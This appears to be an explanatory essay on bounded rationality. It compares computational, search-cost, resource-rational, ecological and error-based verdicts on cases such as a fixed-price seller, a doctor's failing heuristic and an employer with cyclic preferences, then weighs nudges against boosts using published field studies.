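The seller wants at least $21,000 for a house, takes the first offer that reaches this price, and has no idea how likely any offer is. On the computational reading the seller is rational, because the rule only requires comparing each offer with $21,000, which anyone can do. But a seller who demanded $16,000 or $24,500 would be rational for the same reason, so calling this seller rational means little. The seller lacks information, and more computing power would not help.

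On the search-cost reading, whether a seller has set the right acceptance price depends on how much it costs to obtain each offer. As the earlier arithmetic showed, $21,000 is the best price if each offer costs $800, but too low if each costs $200. An economist who knows the market can therefore find fault with a seller who doesn't. Judging the seller by the seller's own information is harder, because without probabilities there is no best price.

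A resource-rational theorist would also consider other ways of selling. At a search cost of $200, the earlier seller who lowered the price after each refusal netted about $120 more than a fixed price of $21,000 would. If adjusting the price takes no more effort, the fixed-price seller falls short of the resource-rational standard. On the ecological reading, a fixed price suits a market where adequate offers come quickly but fails where they never come.

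The error reading gives no basis for criticizing the seller, because a single sale doesn't break any rule of logic or probability. To show an error, a psychologist would need to compare the sale with a second choice. For example, the seller might accept $21,000 from one buyer but refuse the same terms from another who worded them differently.

### A doctor who changes hospitals

A doctor decides which patients need intensive care by looking at one test result. At the first hospital this rule is right for 90 patients in 100. The doctor then moves to a hospital where a faulty machine makes the result worthless, and the same rule is right for only 50 in 100.

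On the ecological reading, the rule stops being rational when the doctor moves to the other hospital. Thorstad thinks it makes little sense to call a heuristic rational or irrational without specifying the environment, since the best-known heuristics all work well in some environments and badly in others. On the computational reading, the rule is as rational as it was before the move, because it takes the same amount of computation at both hospitals.

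The other verdicts depend on whether the doctor could have noticed the rule failing. Suppose the doctor learns what happens to each patient and drops the rule if it is right for six or fewer of the first ten. This check would discard a good rule about 1 per cent of the time and the worthless one about 83 per cent. The check takes little more than a tally, so on the resource-rational reading a doctor who could run it but keeps the worthless rule for months is running a poor program. A doctor who never hears about outcomes can't run the check, and may be doing as well as possible if most hospitals have working machines.

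On the search-cost reading, the doctor should order a second test if it improves decisions by more than it costs. It could improve few decisions at the first hospital but many at the second, though the doctor has no reason to order it at the second before suspecting the machine. On the error reading, it is consistent to trust a test that has always worked. The doctor errs if they see the test fail repeatedly and don't revise that trust as Bayes' rule requires.

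### Two forecasters

Suppose it rains in a town on 70 per cent of days. One forecaster gives a 10 per cent chance of rain and a 90 per cent chance of no rain every day, which is coherent but very inaccurate. Another gives 70 and 32 per cent, which is slightly incoherent because the two add up to 102. If we add the squared errors of the two probabilities, as before, the first forecaster's average error is 1.14 and the second's is 0.4204. Making the second forecast coherent by changing 32 to 30 would only reduce its error to 0.42.

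The first forecaster is the rational one if coherence is the only standard. The second is much better by the success standard, which advocates of the ecological reading prefer. But few psychologists on the error side would defend the first forecaster, because Kahneman and Tversky also wanted people's confidence to match their accuracy.

On the search-cost and resource-rational readings, the importance of each correction depends on how much it would gain. Looking up the town's rainfall would reduce the first forecaster's error by 0.72, while making the second forecaster coherent would reduce theirs by only 0.0004. The second correction is worth making only because subtracting 70 from 100 is so easy, which is also why a limit on computation does not excuse the second forecaster.

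### An employer whose preferences run in a circle

An employer prefers the candidate with the higher test score, unless the scores differ by 3 points or less. In that case she prefers the one with more experience. Ada scored 100 and has three years' experience, Bill scored 103 and has two, and Cleo scored 106 and has one. The employer prefers Ada to Bill and Bill to Cleo, because those scores are close. But she prefers Cleo to Ada, who is 6 points behind.

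Tversky's *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969) uses an employer of this kind to show how a sensible-looking rule can produce a cycle of preferences. If she compares the candidates two at a time and drops the loser, whoever sits out the first comparison gets the job. Ada beats Bill and then loses to Cleo, but if Bill and Cleo are compared first, Bill wins and then loses to Ada.

On the error reading, this is plainly irrational and leaves the employer open to the money pump. Tversky agreed that consistency of this kind is among "the most compelling principles of rational behavior", but he tended to doubt that people who violate it are necessarily irrational. Comparing candidates on one quality at a time is easier than giving each an overall value. He argued that such a method may be better on the whole, even if it sometimes leads to cycles, because it saves effort and avoids mistakes. People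 who use approximations assume that the world is not designed to take advantage of them, but Tversky had designed his experiments to do so.

Tversky's defence is an early form of the resource-rational argument, and it is plausible if cycles are rare. If test scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 15 points and are unrelated to experience, only about one random trio of candidates in 550 would produce a cycle. In a shortlist of similar candidates, with a standard deviation of 5 points, about one trio in 70 would.

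But the employer could use another rule that is just as easy. She could find the top score, set aside everyone more than 3 points below it, and take the most experienced of the rest. She would then pick Bill whatever order she read the applications in. The rule is still not fully consistent, because Ada would get the job if Cleo withdrew. But on the resource-rational reading it is an improvement, because it removes the effect of the order for almost no extra work.

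On the ecological reading, whether the employer should ignore a small lead depends largely on how reliable the test is. If each score has a standard error of 10 points and she knows nothing else about the candidates' ability, a 3-point lead identifies the more able candidate only about 58 per cent of the time, so she loses little by ignoring it. If the standard error is 1 point, the lead is right about 98 per cent of the time, and ignoring it wastes useful information. Cycles can even be useful in some environments. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes animals whose present options indicate which food will soon disappear or return, so choosing in a cycle over time can bring them the most food.

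On the computational reading, the employer has no excuse for her cyclic preferences, because she could count each year of experience as 2 points. The candidates' totals would then be 106, 107 and 108, and she would hire Cleo. On the search-cost reading, it is impossible to say when she should stop interviewing, because an optimal acceptance level requires a value for each candidate, and no set of values can match cyclic preferences.

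It is uncertain how many real people resemble this employer. Tversky's first experiment used eight students whose earlier choices had suggested a cycle. They chose between gambles in five weekly sessions, and six of them tended to take the larger prize when the odds were similar and the better odds when they were far apart, which led to cycles. *Transitivity of preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) re-examined his data along with more than 20 other studies and concluded that unambiguous evidence of such preferences was lacking. According to the Encyclopedia, one difficulty is that people may change their minds between choices. Birnbaum (2010) also found that very few people showed the cycles predicted by a related rule.

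### A person with a notebook

Suppose someone keeps every appointment but would miss most of them without a notebook. While the notebook is at hand, none of the readings gives much reason to criticize this person. Checking the notebook takes a few seconds and prevents a missed appointment, so it is worth the effort on both the search-cost and the resource-rational readings. The notebook also reduces the task to one that a poor memory can manage, and it suits a world in which people make appointments weeks ahead. On the error reading, forgetting is not an error because it involves no contradiction. The person would make an error only by being confident of remembering without the notebook.

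The verdicts differ if the notebook goes missing. On Clark's view, the person has lost part of their memory, but on Simon's, only their environment has become worse. A resource-rational theorist would ask whether the person should have prepared for the loss. Memorizing the appointments might take four minutes a day, or about 24 hours a year. If the person loses a notebook once a year and misses three appointments as a result, they are right to rely on the notebook alone unless those appointments are worth more than 24 hours of their time.

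In the table, a dagger marks a verdict that Tversky, Thorstad or Arkes and colleagues state themselves, either in general terms or for a similar case.

| Case | Computational | Search-cost | Resource-rational | Ecological | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller with a fixed price | Rational, since the rule is easy to apply | Rational if the price balances cost and gain | Falls short if adjusting is as easy | Rational where adequate offers come soon | No error in a single sale |
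| Doctor at the second hospital | Rational, since the work is the same | Should order another test once the fault is known | Irrational if the doctor can check outcomes | Irrational, since the cue fails there† | Error once the doctor ignores the evidence |
| Coherent, inaccurate forecaster | No fault in computing | Should look up the rainfall | Should look up the rainfall | Poor† | Coherent, but too confident |
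| Accurate, slightly incoherent forecaster | No excuse for two numbers | Little to gain from correction | Little to gain from correction | Good† | Small error |
| Employer with a cycle | No excuse for three candidates | No acceptance level is optimal | Defensible if cycles are rare†, but an easy repair exists | Depends on the test and the candidates | Irrational† |
| Person with a notebook | Rational, since the task is now manageable | Rational, since looking costs little | Rational unless a loss would be very costly | Rational while the notebook is at hand | No error unless overconfident |

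### Why the verdicts differ

The readings judge different things about the employer, so their verdicts conflict less than they seem to. Psychologists looking for errors judge her three choices together. Economists judge her rule for when to stop interviewing, and resource-rational theorists judge the program she applies to every vacancy. Researchers who take the ecological reading judge her heuristic together with the candidates she is likely to meet. One can consistently hold that her choices contradict each other and that her program is good. In the notebook case, the thing being judged may be the person together with their tools.

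Theorists also compare the agent with different alternatives under each reading. They compare the seller's fixed price only with other fixed prices on the search-cost reading, but also with gradual adjustment on the resource-rational one. Advocates of the ecological reading test a heuristic against rival methods on the same cases. The employer does worse by the coherence standard than anyone whose choices are consistent, however that person arrived at them. The computational reading sets only a minimum, so it cannot be used to rank two procedures if the agent could complete both.

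The readings also differ in whether their judgement depends on what the forecaster knows. Suppose the first forecaster has just arrived from a town where it rains on 10 per cent of days. The forecasts are poor by the success standard from the first morning, although they are consistent with everything the newcomer believes. Lieder and Griffiths' weaker optimum depends on what the person knows, so under it the first forecast is reasonable but the hundredth is not, because by then the newcomer has seen the local weather.

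Some verdicts depend more than others on the agent's surroundings. The employer's preferences form a cycle in any city, but the doctor's rule is good at one hospital and useless at the next. On the resource-rational reading, the verdict on the doctor stays the same after a move if the theorist has already included hospitals with faulty machines in the analysis and weighted them correctly. If one hospital in five has such a machine, the best program surely includes the ten-patient check, but if only one in 10,000 does, the check may not be worth the effort.

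### Changing the choice or teaching the chooser

These differences matter to a government that wants people to save more or eat better. In *Nudging and Boosting*, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) distinguish two kinds of policy. A nudge changes how options are presented, without forbidding any or changing their cost much. A boost improves people's ability to choose for themselves. Grüne-Yanoff and Hertwig (2016) connected nudging with research on systematic biases and boosting with research on simple heuristics, two programmes that interpret Simon differently.

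In Save More Tomorrow, a well-known nudge, employees can agree in advance to increase their pension contributions with future pay rises. People find it easier to give up money they don't yet have, and inertia then keeps them in the scheme. The nudge relies on both weaknesses without trying to correct them. As an example of a boost, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff describe a course that taught owners of very small businesses to keep business and household money in separate drawers and to move cash between them only with a written IOU. It improved their financial practices more than a standard accounting course did.

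Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff suggest distinguishing nudges from boosts by what happens when the policy ends. If behaviour returns to what it was, the policy was probably a nudge, and if the change lasts, it was more likely a boost. In one study, people who had learned from a computer tutorial to turn probabilities into counts were still as good at it 15 weeks later.

The second hospital could nudge the doctor by moving the faulty result to the back of the patient's file. This would help immediately, but only at that hospital. Teaching the doctor to check a rule on ten patients takes more effort, but the skill would still be useful at a third hospital.

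A person's view of bounded rationality does not determine which policy they should choose. Someone who accepts the error reading can still favour teaching, since graduate students with statistical training broke the conjunction rule less often than undergraduates. Someone who accepts the ecological reading can favour changing the environment, and Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff count some such changes as boosts. The notebook example shows that the boundary between nudges and boosts is unclear. If the notebook is taken away, the missed appointments return, as with a nudge, but someone who has learned to rely on notebooks will buy another, as with a boost.

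Direct comparisons do not clearly favor nudging or boosting. Van Roekel, Reinhard and Grimmelikhuijsen (2021), in *Improving hand hygiene in hospitals*, tried both on nurses in a Dutch hospital. The nudge presented hand washing to nurses on one ward as a moment of care for the patient, and the boost taught nurses on another ward about the risks of infection. A third ward carried on as usual. Both methods improved hand washing. The nudge had the stronger immediate effect, while the effect of the boost held steady for a week after the teaching ended. But the researchers tried each method on only one ward and did not assign the wards at random, so other differences between the wards could explain the result.

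The effects of a nudge can also outlast it. In *Defaults at Work*, a field experiment on standing desks, the most effective intervention raised the rate of standing to 18.8 per cent. A week after it ended, the rate was 10.7 per cent, still above the starting level. Coaching had no effect. These results count against the idea that only teaching has lasting effects, although coaching people to stand is a weak test of boosting if they already know how.

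*A randomized field experiment comparing nudges and boosts for household electricity conservation* (Paunov, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues, 2026) followed 140 student dwellings in Stockholm. Some students saw how their electricity use compared with other people's. Others scanned stickers on their appliances for weekly tips, such as how to defrost a freezer. The researchers expected the advantage of the tips to grow as students learned more, but the treatments' effects did not change strongly over time.

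The average effect of such policies is small in any case. Kaiser, Kloidt and colleagues (2025), in *A Meta-Meta-Analysis of Behavior Change Interventions*, combined 269 meta-analyses of incentives, nudges and boosts, covering 6,327 randomized trials. The average effect was 0.173 before they corrected for the tendency to publish only successes, and 0.063 afterwards. Because they pooled the three types of policy, the average does not show whether nudges or boosts work better. They estimated that true effects have a standard deviation of 0.129. If those effects follow a bell curve, nearly a third of the policies do nothing or make matters worse, so a hospital should test a nudge or boost on its own wards before relying on it.
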